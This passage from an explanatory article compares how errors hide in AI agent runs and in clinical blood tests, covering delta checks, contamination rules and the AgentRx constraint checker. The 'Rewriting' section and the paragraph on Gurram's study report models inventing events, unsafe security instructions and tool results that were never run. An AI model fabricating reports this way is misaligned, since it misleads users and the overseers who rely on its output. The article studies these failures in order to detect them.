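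An agent's second mistake can hide its first by cancelling out the effect on a total. Suppose the agent forgets to remove duplicate orders, which adds £600,000 to annual sales, and then leaves out a small region that sold £600,000. The total will match the company's accounts, so people will be less likely to check the monthly trend and the regional breakdown, which may both be wrong.

It is unclear how often a second mistake offsets the first. The 343 runs that succeeded despite a marked mistake may include some such cases, but Rahman and colleagues counted any success as a recovery, whether the agent fixed the mistake or made another that offset it. In many of these runs, the agent probably did fix its mistake. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs with a first mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents, and the researchers attribute the difference to failing tests,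 which prompt software agents to make repairs.

### Loss of detail

If the agent's notes on the sales run contain only "loaded twelve months of sales", anyone working from them, including the agent, has lost the best clue, the file name. Agents on long tasks often have to shorten their history because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* notes that this process, called compaction, can silently drop constraints set earlier in the session.

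Rahman and colleagues had a category for "over-summarized context" but found no cases of it in 6,967 classified mistakes. This is weak evidence that over-summarizing is rare. The runs averaged about 30 steps, so many may have been too short to need their context summarized. The judges also classified only steps that annotators had marked as wrong, and a summary can lose a clue without itself being a wrong step.

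Error messages lose detail too. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad response from another. The main model provider was unavailable, and daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup's response included this explanation, but one program wrapped the response in a general 502 error, a second never read the text inside, and a third reduced what was left to a code and a short phrase. The operator could see that the digest had failed but could not tell why.

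In laboratories, the missing detail is often how someone took the blood. Lorde and colleagues describe a study by Asif and colleagues that found 96 EDTA-contaminated samples over four months. The researchers spoke to 64 of the staff who had taken them. By then, 12 no longer remembered the sample, but the other 52 all recalled opening the tubes to put blood in, against the recommended method. A finished specimen looks the same whether or not someone opened the tube, so the researchers could learn this only by asking.

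### Rewriting

Language models can also turn a sign of failure into believable prose. The best-documented examples come from Wu's study of one system that had run continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026. The system carried out about 40 scheduled jobs using models from eight providers, and sent its results to its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. It included an incident only if something had been failing for a period while every automatic indicator looked healthy, and if a full written investigation followed.

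Each investigation reconstructed the chain of causes from the first fault to what the user saw. It then named a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Skipped operational steps and faulty diagnostic tools | 8 |
| Errors suppressed or stripped of their cause | 5 |
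| Code based on a false assumption about its surroundings | 4 |
| Fabrication | 4 |
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 |

One fabrication began with a malformed character in text from the web. A nightly job used a model to extract themes from about 290 notes, then sent a second request to combine them. The malformed character cut a request short, and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. A logging function wrote the error message to the program's normal output instead of its error channel. The next program treated this output as the extracted themes and cached it.

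The model that was supposed to combine the themes therefore received error messages instead. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send the log messages to the error channel, which kept them out of the cache.

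In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary reply. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and gave him invented instructions for changing his computer's security settings. In a third, a model inferred from a list of relevant research papers that the owner's project had been released, and announced a version that existed only in the internal change log.

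In the fourth incident, a weekly review failed to get an answer from the model, so a simple text filter sent leftover headings instead and recorded the model as their author. Wu also counts this as fabrication, although no model rewrote anything. The invented release began with accurate papers, not an error. Only the platform crisis and the security instructions are clear cases of a model turning a sign of trouble into misleading prose.

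These cases show that rewriting happens, but not how often. They come from one system with one human operator, who classified the incidents with Claude. Claude, an AI model, had also helped build the system, investigate the failures and draft the paper. No independent person checked the categories. Wu acknowledges that the operators may have found what they expected, and does not claim that the same proportions would hold elsewhere. But the investigation reports are public, so others can check the chains of events.

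A model may also invent a result when it has received none. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the surrounding program let a model write a tool request and a final answer together, then ended the run before carrying out the request.

People who interpret laboratory results can find a plausible medical explanation for a fault in the specimen. EDTA slows clotting tests by binding calcium. Some patients have antibodies against clotting factors, called inhibitors, that can also slow these tests. Lorde and colleagues report an Australian quality exercise in which 42 laboratories received plasma containing EDTA. Of these, 68% concluded that the plasma came from a patient with an inhibitor, and only one identified EDTA as the cause.

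### What a later check cannot recover

However good a check is, it can't recover information that its evidence no longer contains. Let X be the early state, which in the sales run is whether the agent loaded the right file or the wrong one. Let Y be the notes that later steps work from, and Z the final report. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is zero if Z gives no help at all. If X affects Z only through Y, then:

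I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This standard result is called the data-processing inequality, and the proof is short. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be divided in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero here because X affects Z only through Y. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

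Suppose the two files are equally likely to be loaded, so X contains one bit of information. If the notes always give the file name, they preserve the whole bit. If they give it in a random half of runs and contain no other clue, they preserve half a bit. A reader of the notes would then know the file in half the runs and have to guess in the rest, and so would be right 75% of the time. Nobody working only from the report could do better. If the notes never give the name, every reader has to guess in every run.

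The two files would produce different charts, but to someone who knows nothing about either year, growth of 2% a month with a dip in August is equally believable for either. Similarly, a potassium result of 3.7 mmol/L could come from a true value of 3.7, or from a true value of 2.9 in a sample contaminated with 0.4 mmol/L of K2EDTA. Measuring the potassium in the same tube ten more times would not show which.

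The limit depends on what the checker can see. A full trajectory still contains the file name, so the inequality doesn't prevent a checker who reads the whole trajectory from finding the error. Rahman and colleagues' annotators found first mistakes that AI judges missed in the same trajectories, so the judges overlooked evidence that was available to them. Adding judges might turn up a clue that one judge missed, but it won't help if they all read the same notes and the notes no longer contain the clue.

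What helps then is evidence that reaches the checker by another route. If W is this second source, the total information becomes:

I(X;Y,W) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W|Y)

The second source is useful only insofar as it adds information about X that Y lacks. The manager's memory of a good August or a fresh, properly taken blood specimen would add such information, but a second summary written from the same notes would not.

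Gurram's experiment inserted a wrong value into the first tool call. Three AI judges scored the final answers against reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which didn't include the correct weather. By their majority verdict, the wrong value raised the error rate by only 2.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance. A program that recalculated what the tools should have returned measured an increase of 22 points on the same pairs of runs.

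## Checking whether the parts of one run agree

Gurram's recalculating program could measure the damage because it had a list of what every tool should have returned. Nobody has that list outside an experiment. But the parts of a single specimen or run often have to agree with one another, so a check can compare them without an answer key or an earlier result.

### A diluted blood specimen

Blood holds equal amounts of positive and negative charge. A routine chemistry panel measures the main positive ion, sodium (Na), and the two main negative ones, chloride (Cl) and bicarbonate (HCO3). The anion gap is the difference between them:

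anion gap = Na − (Cl + HCO3)

A healthy person's gap is often around 12 mmol/L. The gap is above zero because blood contains negative ions that the formula leaves out, such as the protein albumin.

Suppose a nurse draws blood from a line that is delivering saline, a salt solution. If the fluid makes up a fraction f of the specimen, each result becomes:

measured value = (1 − f) × true value + f × value in the fluid

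The table applies this to one patient, using the fluid compositions listed in *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* (Shean, Maucione and Spies, 2025). Saline contains 154 mmol/L each of sodium and chloride. Lactated Ringer's, another common fluid, contains 130 mmol/L of sodium, 109 mmol/L of chloride and 4 mmol/L of potassium.

| | Patient's blood | With 10% saline | With 30% saline | With 10% Ringer's |
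|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 140 | 141.4 | 144.2 | 139.0 |
| Chloride | 104 | 109.0 | 119.0 | 104.5 |
| Bicarbonate | 24 | 21.6 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Potassium | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Anion gap | 12 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |

Each value in the 10% saline column is believable on its own, but the combination is suspicious because saline raises chloride while diluting everything it doesn't contain. The anion gap follows the same formula as the individual results. Saline has a gap of 154 − 154 = 0, so 10% saline lowers the patient's gap by a tenth, from 12 to 10.8. Ringer's has a gap of 21, so it raises the patient's gap, and a rule that flags low gaps would miss it.

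Shean and colleagues describe a simulation in which 10% fluid contamination pushed several results beyond the error laboratories allow. But a gap of 10.8 is normal, and many uncontaminated patients have values like these four, so the pattern is a weak clue at 10% contamination, though a much stronger one at 30%.

### How much contamination the checks find

Fluids containing glucose distort a panel far more. A 5% glucose (dextrose) solution contains about 278 mmol/L, more than fifty times the usual concentration in blood. Nicholas Spies gives an example in a podcast about *Automating the Detection of IV Fluid Contamination Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2024), a study he led. A confused patient in an emergency department was receiving saline with 5% dextrose when the first panel showed a glucose of about 55 mmol/L. The doctors gave insulin, and the patient soon had a seizure. A fingertip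 test found almost no measurable glucose.

A very high glucose with an ordinary anion gap is suspicious, because diabetic ketoacidosis, a common cause of very high glucose, adds acids to the blood that widen the gap. If the patient's true glucose was about 5, then roughly 19% of the specimen was fluid, and a true gap of 12 would have read about 10.

Baron, Mermel and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of preanalytic laboratory testing errors using a statistically guided protocol*, turned this reasoning into a rule. Experts labelled critically high glucose results as real or spurious, and a program built decision trees to separate the two. The trees used the glucose, the gap and the patient's average glucose over the previous 30 days. For everyday use, the laboratory adopted a simpler rule that needs only the current specimen. It flags a glucose above 44 mmol/L with a gap of 15 or less.

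The rule caught 14 of 43 contaminated samples with a glucose above 28, and 14 of 19 with a glucose above 44, according to Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*. These must be the same 14 samples, because the rule doesn't flag anything below 44. That cut-off alone accounts for 24 of the 29 misses. If a patient's true glucose is 5, fluid has to make up about 14% of the specimen before the reading passes 44. However, the rule flagged no genuine results.

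Spies and colleagues wanted a method that worked for many fluids. They took data from a collection of about 2.5 million panels and gave it to an unsupervised model, which learns patterns without labelled examples. The model placed each panel on a two-dimensional map, with similar panels close together. The researchers then simulated how 54,000 real panels would have looked with various amounts of ten fluids mixed in, and found where these fell on the map. A new panel was suspicious if it landed in an area with many simulated panels and few real ones.

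The area under the model's precision-recall curve was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. This measure summarizes how precise the flags remain as the model catches more of the errors. Experts then reviewed 100 consecutive flags and judged 78 correct. The flagged panels included 58 contaminated ones that the laboratory's usual checks had missed. CLN's *The Sample*, a laboratory newsletter, reports that 49 panels contained 56 results in the critical range.

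But Shean and colleagues report that when Spies and colleagues simulated contamination with 10% saline, the model flagged only 3% of the specimens. It would therefore probably miss the specimen in the table. The model probably flags so few because too many real patients have similar results.

A later system from the same research group combines several models trained on simulated contamination. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 99.3% on the group's own data, and 100% and 98.0% on another institution's. Shean and colleagues put contamination at around 1% of samples where staff routinely draw blood from lines. At that rate, a system with the other institution's figures would raise about two false alarms for every contaminated sample. Over a year, the system flagged 2.5% of panels, while the laboratory's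 usual checks flagged 0.1%. Experts disagreed with many of the extra flags, but no definitive test for contamination exists, so we don't know how often the experts were right.

Reading the results by eye isn't a good alternative. Shean and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 928,000 panels in which the contaminated panels that staff caught contained about 18% to 24% fluid on average. Trained staff did poorly at recognizing simulated contamination, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, did worse, as Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) note in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*.

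EDTA, the tube additive that can hide a low potassium, leaves a different pattern. It adds potassium and binds calcium, magnesium and zinc. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase needs zinc to work, so its measured activity may fall as well. *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* explains these effects but warns that only measuring EDTA directly can reveal mild contamination. *The Order of Draw during Blood Collection* (Bazzano, Galazzi and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Cornes and colleagues that found EDTA in 28 of 117 samples with a potassium of at least 6.0 mmol/L. That study also concluded that only measuring EDTA itself could confidently identify low concentrations. Checking for the pattern may therefore miss the small amounts that make a low potassium look normal.

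### When agreement adds no evidence

A blood count reports the number of red cells, their average volume and the haematocrit, which is the share of the blood that red cells take up. A doctor who sees a low red cell count and a low haematocrit might think that each confirms the other. But the analyser used by Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, doesn't measure haematocrit. It calculates it:

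haematocrit = red cell count × average cell volume

With 4.5 trillion cells per litre and an average cell volume of 90 femtolitres (a femtolitre is a millionth of a billionth of a litre), the haematocrit is 0.405. If the analyser wrongly counts 3.6 trillion cells per litre, it will report a haematocrit of 0.324, so both results will be too low but will still agree with each other.

In the notation used for information loss, let A and B be measured values and C a value calculated from them. Then C adds nothing about the early state X:

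I(X;A,B,C) = I(X;A,B)

The anion gap is also calculated, from sodium, chloride and bicarbonate, so it adds no evidence to those three results. It is useful because the three are measured separately, and contamination can disturb the relation that normally holds between them in blood. An error in the specimen cannot disturb the relation between haematocrit and red cell count, because the analyser creates that relation when it calculates the haematocrit from the count.

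Separate measurements can agree despite an error. A blood analyser measures haemoglobin and red cells independently, but fluid in the sample dilutes both by the same proportion, so the amount of haemoglobin per cell stays normal. The diluted sample's blood count looks like that of someone with anaemia.

An error that replaces the whole specimen is even harder to detect. If a tube contains another patient's blood, the test results will still be consistent with each other, because the blood came from a real person. Sürmeli and colleagues explain that a model can't learn to recognize such a swap from one set of results, so researchers train these models on pairs of specimens.

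Repeating the measurement doesn't help with either kind of error. *Spurious life-threatening hypermagnesemia caused by a preanalytical error* describes an intensive-care patient whose test results showed critically low sodium, potassium and chloride, and magnesium too high to be compatible with life. Following the standard procedure, laboratory staff first repeated the tests on the same tube, which could only have exposed a fault in the analyser. They then asked the ward staff how they had taken the blood, and recommended a new sample.

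### Relations to check in an agent's run

When an agent's task has no fixed output to compare against, Huo and colleagues suggest checking relations with two methods from software testing. Property-based testing checks that the output has certain properties whatever the input. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes the input and checks that the output changes as it should. For example, if every sale in a file doubles, the totals should double and the growth rate should stay the same. Huo and colleagues add that developers may inspect an agent's steps in monitoring software but seldom turn what they look for into automatic tests.

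Data analysis has many such relations. Suppose an agent has 12,000 orders worth £6.0 million and needs to know each customer's region. It joins the orders to a customer table, matching rows by customer number. Each order has one customer, so the result should still have 12,000 rows. If 600 orders worth £300,000 belong to customers who appear twice in the customer table, the result will have 12,600 rows and a total of £6.3 million. Comparing the row counts and totals before and after the join would reveal the problem.

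The row count alone could miss the error if the join also dropped 600 orders whose customers were missing from the table, because there would be 12,000 rows again. Comparing the order numbers would expose both faults.

Units need checking as well. The average order in this example is worth £500. If the agent had misread a column in thousands of pounds as pounds, the average would be 50p, which is easier to recognize as absurd than an annual total of £6,000 in a long log.

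Another check is to trace a claim in the final report to the step that should support it. If an agent says it excluded trial accounts, the log should contain a query that excludes them. This check compares two parts of the run, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Finally, a second program can recompute a result by a different route, for instance by calculating annual sales directly from the orders instead of adding up the monthly totals. If the agent lost some orders while grouping them by month, the two answers will differ. Comparing the agent's annual figure with its monthly totals won't reveal the missing orders if the agent got that figure by adding up those totals. Using a different route also won't reveal errors in the source file if both calculations start from it.

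### AgentRx

Barke and colleagues built AgentRx to automate checks of this kind. It searches a failed run for the critical step, the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover.

AgentRx first converts the log into a standard format. A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions the run should satisfy. Some apply to every run and come from the tool descriptions and any written policy. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the example of a rule against deleting data without the user's confirmation. The model writes others as it goes through the run, using the task and the steps so far.

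Each constraint has a guard, which specifies when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For instance, a constraint about cancelling orders doesn't apply to a step that only looks up a product. Ordinary code tests assertions about structured data, and a language model tests those that depend on meaning, such as whether a customer really agreed to a cancellation. The model must ignore any criterion it can't decide from the evidence, so unclear cases pass.

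In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer how many T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that used code to count the available options in the tool's response and compare the count with the agent's, and the two didn't match. This check recomputed the number by a different method, since the agent had got its number by reading the list.

AgentRx logs each violation with its step and the evidence. A language-model judge then receives the task, the run and this log, and chooses the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. The judge can disregard a violation that seems mistaken or irrelevant.

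Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on their 170 failed runs, mainly using GPT-5. The table shows how often the judge named the exact critical step with and without the log, averaged over three trials of each version.

| Type of run | Runs | Judge alone | Judge with violation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-computing incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
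| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Overall, the log raised the number of correct answers from about 83 to about 94 of the 170. Nearly all the improvement came from customer service and the mixed tasks. The cloud runs had a median of only three steps, so the judge had few wrong steps to choose from. On web and file tasks, the log hardly changed the number of exact answers, but it cut the judge's average error from 22.5 steps to 14.9.

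Barke and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 75% over an earlier method, which Zhang and colleagues designed for a different kind of log. Comparing against the judge working alone is a better test of whether the constraints help.

The benefit also depends on the model and on how it writes the constraints. With OpenAI's o3 in place of GPT-5, the log alone lowered accuracy on customer service from 29.1% to 27.4%. When GPT-5 wrote all the constraints at once after seeing the whole run, accuracy on the mixed tasks fell to 47.4%, lower than with the judge alone. This cheaper version cost about 18 cents a run, compared with 5 cents for the judge.

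A violation can also point to the wrong kind of fault. In one cloud run, a query failed because the agent couldn't reach the database, but most of the violations were about how the agent had written the query. AgentRx can optionally use a model to remove constraints likely to cause false alarms.

All 170 runs had failed, so the experiment can't show how often a successful run would violate a constraint. Many probably would, because when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the constraints, it found 356 violations in the 39 customer-service runs, where the human annotators had marked 52 failures. One failure can violate several constraints, but about nine violations per run is a lot for a reviewer who doesn't yet know whether anything went wrong. AgentRx has shown that constraints can help to locate an error in a run that is known to have failed. Testing whether they can also detect failures would require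 successful runs.

### Checking the sales run

Most of the checks described above would pass in the sales run, even though the agent had loaded the wrong year's file:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The loaded file appears in the folder listing | Pass |
| The file has the expected columns and twelve months | Pass |
| Rows before cleaning = rows kept + duplicates removed | Pass |
| All amounts are in one currency after conversion | Pass |
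| Monthly totals add up to a total calculated directly from the orders | Pass |
| A second program finds the same trend in the same file | Pass |
| The file's name matches the year the manager asked for | Fail |
| The order dates fall within the year the manager asked for | Fail |

The first six checks compare the file with itself, with work based on it, or with general expectations that both files meet. The older file passes them because it is a complete and genuine set of sales. More checks of this kind would make the report look better tested without making the error easier to find.

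The last two checks compare the file with the manager's request. An agent run is easier to check this way than a blood test, because sales records usually contain dates and the request is part of the run, while nothing in a routine blood count identifies the patient. A constraint requiring the data to cover the requested year would be violated at step 3, before the agent had built anything on the wrong file. AgentRx could in principle generate such a constraint, but nobody has tested it on this example.

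Either check can fail. If the file gives months without years, only its name can reveal the error. If a colleague has saved the older data under the newer year's name, the name will match, so only full dates can reveal the error.

Both checks also depend on knowing which year the manager meant. If the agent restated her request at step 1 with the earlier year, a check based on that restatement would find the name and the dates correct. The check should instead work out the year from the manager's original words, the date of her request and the end date of the company's financial year.

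## Comparing a result with earlier results and other runs

Comparing the results within one specimen can't expose a "wrong blood in tube" error, in which the blood came from someone other than the patient named on the label. If someone swaps the labels on two patients' tubes, each patient gets the other's results. Sürmeli and colleagues put the rate of these errors at about 1 in 1,000 samples, and suspect that this is too low because hospitals underreport them. *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* cites estimates from 0.03 to 17 per 1,000, so the true rate is very uncertain. It also cites a hospital where printing barcode labels at the bedside cut these errors by 92%.

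To catch the remaining errors, a laboratory needs information about the named patient that didn't come from the tube, usually the patient's previous result.

### The delta check

Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the delta check in 1974 as a way to find misidentified specimens, according to Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. One way to set the limit on how far a result may change is the reference change value, or RCV:

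RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa, the analytical variation, is how much repeated measurements of one specimen scatter, as a percentage of their average. CVi, the within-subject variation, is how much a healthy person's true level moves around its own average. The two sources are independent, so their squares add. The √2 is there because the earlier result varies as much as the new one, which doubles the variance of the difference. The multiplier z is 1.96 if chance alone should cross the limit 5% of the time, and 2.58 if it should do so 1% of the time.

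Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, give figures for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. CVa was 2.5% and CVi was 4.7%, so with z at 1.96:

RCV = 1.414 × 1.96 × √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 1.414 × 1.96 × 5.324 ≈ 14.8%

If a patient's last creatinine was 80 µmol/L, a new result from 68 to 92 would pass the check. Yilmaz and colleagues chose a z of 2.58, which widens the limit to 19%. A result of 95 would then pass, though it would fail at the narrower limit.

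With the wider limit, about 1% of sound results should fail, but 937 of 5,484 (17%) did, with no known error in the data. The formula assumes a healthy person in a steady state, but hospital patients fall ill, get treatment and recover, and some of the previous results were almost a year old. Hong and colleagues also found more failures than expected in 491,699 pairs of inpatient results. The 99% limit flagged 8.2% of creatinine results and 35.3% of glucose results, while their laboratory's existing limits flagged 2.1% and 2.5%. Some laboratories therefore base their limits on the changes they see in their own patients.

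A failed check doesn't show whether the specimen or the patient has changed. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, flag any fall in haemoglobin of more than 18%. Their check would have caught the false reading in Zoubi's report, but it would also have flagged a real fall caused by the haemorrhage the doctors feared. The faulty specimen may also be the earlier one, and Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advise investigating both. Many patients have no earlier result. In the data Yilmaz and colleagues used, 27% of creatinine results had no earlier result from the past year.

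### Which quantities to compare

A quantity used to expose a swap should stay nearly constant within each person and differ widely between people. Laboratories summarize this with the index of individuality, which is the variation within a person (CVi) divided by the variation between people (CVg). Rimac and colleagues recommend delta checks for quantities with a low index, generally below 0.6.

The reason is that, ignoring measurement error, the difference between two specimens from the same person has a standard deviation of √2 × CVi, while for specimens from two different people it is √2 × √(CVi² + CVg²). The table uses the variation figures from Rimac and colleagues. Its last column assumes healthy people, normally distributed values and a limit that 5% of sound pairs exceed.

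| Quantity | CVi | CVg | Index | Spread of differences, same person | Spread of differences, two people | Swaps that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average red-cell volume | 0.8% | 3.9% | 0.21 | 1.1% | 5.6% | 69% |
| Creatinine | 4.4% | 16.2% | 0.27 | 6.2% | 23.7% | 61% |
| Haemoglobin | 2.7% | 6.2% | 0.44 | 3.8% | 9.6% | 43% |
| Potassium | 3.9% | 5.3% | 0.74 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 25% |

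Potassium stays within narrow limits in everyone, so when two patients' samples are swapped, the wrong value is often close enough to the patient's earlier result to pass the check. Comparing red-cell volume works much better, but it still misses about three swaps in ten because many people have red cells of similar size.

The evidence from real specimens is more mixed. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tried their limits on 43 real errors, 12 of them mislabelled specimens. The red-cell volume limit caught only 4 of the 12, the creatinine limit caught 10, and all the limits together caught every one. Twelve is a small sample, and the red-cell volume limit was 4%, nearly twice what healthy variation alone would suggest. The laboratory's staff had already found all 43 errors in their usual review of results, so the test doesn't show how well the limits would catch errors that the staff had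 missed. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* (2020) found that delta checks performed poorly in children, and that their accuracy had little to do with the index of individuality. The index is a sensible guide to which quantities to try first, but a laboratory still has to test them on its own patients.

### Swapping specimens on purpose

Confirmed mix-ups are too rare to train or test a model on, so researchers simulate them. They take pairs of results, each pair from one patient, swap the second results between patients in about half the pairs, and test whether a method can identify the altered pairs. A guest on a podcast from the journal Clinical Chemistry compared training a model on tens of thousands of these swaps to giving it thousands of years of human experience.

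Rosenbaum and Baron used 11 chemistry results from patients who had all 11 tests twice within 36 hours. Their best model, which used the values, the changes and the speed of change together, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, according to *Clinlabomics*, well above delta checks on single analytes. This area is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen swapped pair a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When run on live results, the model flagged 217 samples. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024) report in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* that Rosenbaum and Baron looked up 23 of these and could explain most by the patient's condition or treatment. Dialysis, for example, changes several results at once, much as another person's blood would.

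In *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), Farrell compared models with laboratory professionals at detecting mislabelled samples. The data were electrolyte, urea and creatinine results from two specimens taken within a week. The best of eight models, a neural network trained on 127,256 sets of results, classified 92.1% of the test cases correctly, and the worst, a simple decision tree, classified 86.5% correctly. Fifty professionals, who reviewed 500 of the cases, averaged 77.8%. The professionals saw only anonymous results, though, whereas in practice they could have checked whether the patient had just had dialysis.

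Mitani and colleagues gave their model a longer history in *Highly accurate and explainable detection of specimen mix-up* (2020). Each case consisted of four successive examinations with at least 11 of 15 common tests, and the researchers shuffled the last examination between patients. Lorde and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.9984, compared with 0.9378 for delta checks on the same data.

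Sürmeli and colleagues tested how few blood count values a model needs to detect sample mix-ups. They exchanged blood counts only between patients on the same ward on the same day, where real mix-ups are likely and patients may resemble one another. The average volume of the red cells, the variation in their size and the average haemoglobin in each were enough for an F1 score above 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is high only when both are high. Using more than six values brought little further improvement.

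Red cells live for about four months, so these averages change slowly unless the patient receives a transfusion. Sürmeli and colleagues therefore excluded samples taken within 90 days of a transfusion. The three values are also poor at detecting dilution, because infusion fluid spreads the cells out without changing them. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's study included 30 specimens with both an infusion error and a blood count. The limit for red-cell volume caught 6 of them, and the limit for haemoglobin caught 17.

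Comparing a result with an old one is also less useful than comparing it with a recent one. The neural networks in *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks* reached an area under the curve of 0.994 with a 14-test panel when the two specimens were less than a day and a half apart. The area was lower, but still above 0.95, when they were five to ten days apart.

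All of these scores come from data in which about half the specimens were swaps. On a ward where closer to 1 in 1,000 specimens is a swap, a much smaller share of the flags would be correct. Routine data are also less tidy. Farrell and colleagues later wrote in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) that existing models weren't fit for daily use, partly because they couldn't handle missing values.

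### Watching many patients at once

Suppose a calibration fault raises every sodium result by 2%. A patient with a true sodium of 140 mmol/L gets a result of 142.8, which is normal, and a delta check passes it because 2% is within the limit. The fault is easier to detect in the average of many patients' results. If individual results have a standard deviation of 4 mmol/L, the fault moves each one by only 0.7 standard deviations. The average of 50 patients' results has a standard deviation of 4 ÷ √50, or about 0.57 mmol/L, so the fault moves the average by nearly five standard deviations.

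A moving average follows the most recent results, dropping the oldest each time a new one arrives. A common variant, the exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent results more weight:

new average = λ × new result + (1 − λ) × old average

A larger λ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the average respond faster but also makes it noisier.

These averages can move without any fault. If a kidney clinic sends its samples at ten every morning, average creatinine will rise at ten every morning. Duan and colleagues, whose 2021 study Lorde and colleagues describe, dealt with this by regression. They adjusted the results for the patient's sex, department and diagnosis, and for whether the patient was staying in hospital. The researchers then added artificial errors to real results and counted how many patients each method let through before it raised an alarm:

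| Analyte | Size of error | Patients affected, best method without adjustment | Patients affected, best method with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 2% | 83.4 | 56.5 |
| Chloride | 5% | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 16% | 126.0 | 51.5 |
| Creatinine | 12% | 199.8 | 56.2 |

The adjustment helped most with creatinine, which varies widely between people, so the results depend heavily on who is in the queue.

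Yilmaz and colleagues combined the two approaches in their moving percentage of failed delta checks. Each patient scores +1 if creatinine has risen by more than 19% since the last result, −1 if it has fallen by more than 19%, and 0 otherwise. The program averages the scores of the latest 20 patients who have an earlier result. If nine score +1, one scores −1 and the rest score 0, the average is (9 − 1) ÷ 20, or 40%. An alarm sounds when the average is above +35% or below −30% three times in a row. The signs matter because 17% of results fail the delta check even without a fault. Those rises and falls largely cancel out, but a calibration fault pushes all the results in the same direction.

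Yilmaz and colleagues divided a week of results into 55 batches and added errors of 15% in each direction. Although the errors were smaller than the 19% limit, they pushed enough patients over it to set off the alarm. The median number of patients affected was 34 for upward errors and 29 for downward ones, and the median delay was 18 minutes. The method caught 106 of the 110 simulated faults (96%) and raised a false alarm in 8 of the 55 unaltered batches, a specificity of about 86%. The researchers chose the alarm limits using these same simulations, so the method may do a little worse on new data.

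These methods don't help much with a single mislabelled tube. One wrong result moves an average of 50 results by a fiftieth of the error, and it usually moves the percentage of failed delta checks by 5 points. Duan and colleagues found that none of their methods was good at detecting random errors, and Lorde and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of such monitoring. A laboratory therefore needs delta checks on individual results to catch isolated mistakes, as well as moving averages to catch errors that affect many results.

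### An agent's earlier output

For an agent that does the same job every month, last month's report can play the part of the earlier specimen. The RCV formula carries over if we reinterpret its terms. CVa becomes the variation between repeated runs on the same data, since an agent may clean the data slightly differently each time. CVi becomes the ordinary variation in the business from month to month. If these are 1% and 4%, and sales have no strong trend or season:

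limit = 1.414 × 1.96 × √(1² + 4²) ≈ 11.4%

This limit would catch an agent that had read figures in thousands of pounds as pounds, but it would miss the faulty join described earlier, which raised total sales by only 5%.

When an agent's result changes too little from an earlier one, that can be as much a sign of an error as when it changes too much. Laboratory delta checks mostly flag large changes, so an ordinary one would pass the sales run, whose chart matches last year's report. Two different years almost never produce the same twelve monthly totals, so a rule that also flagged exact matches would catch the error.

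Neither rule helps if the earlier report contains the same mistake. For example, if an agent has counted trial accounts as customers since its first report, comparing the monthly reports won't reveal the error. These rules are proposals, and the laboratory results don't show how many agent errors they would catch.

### Reference sets of successful runs

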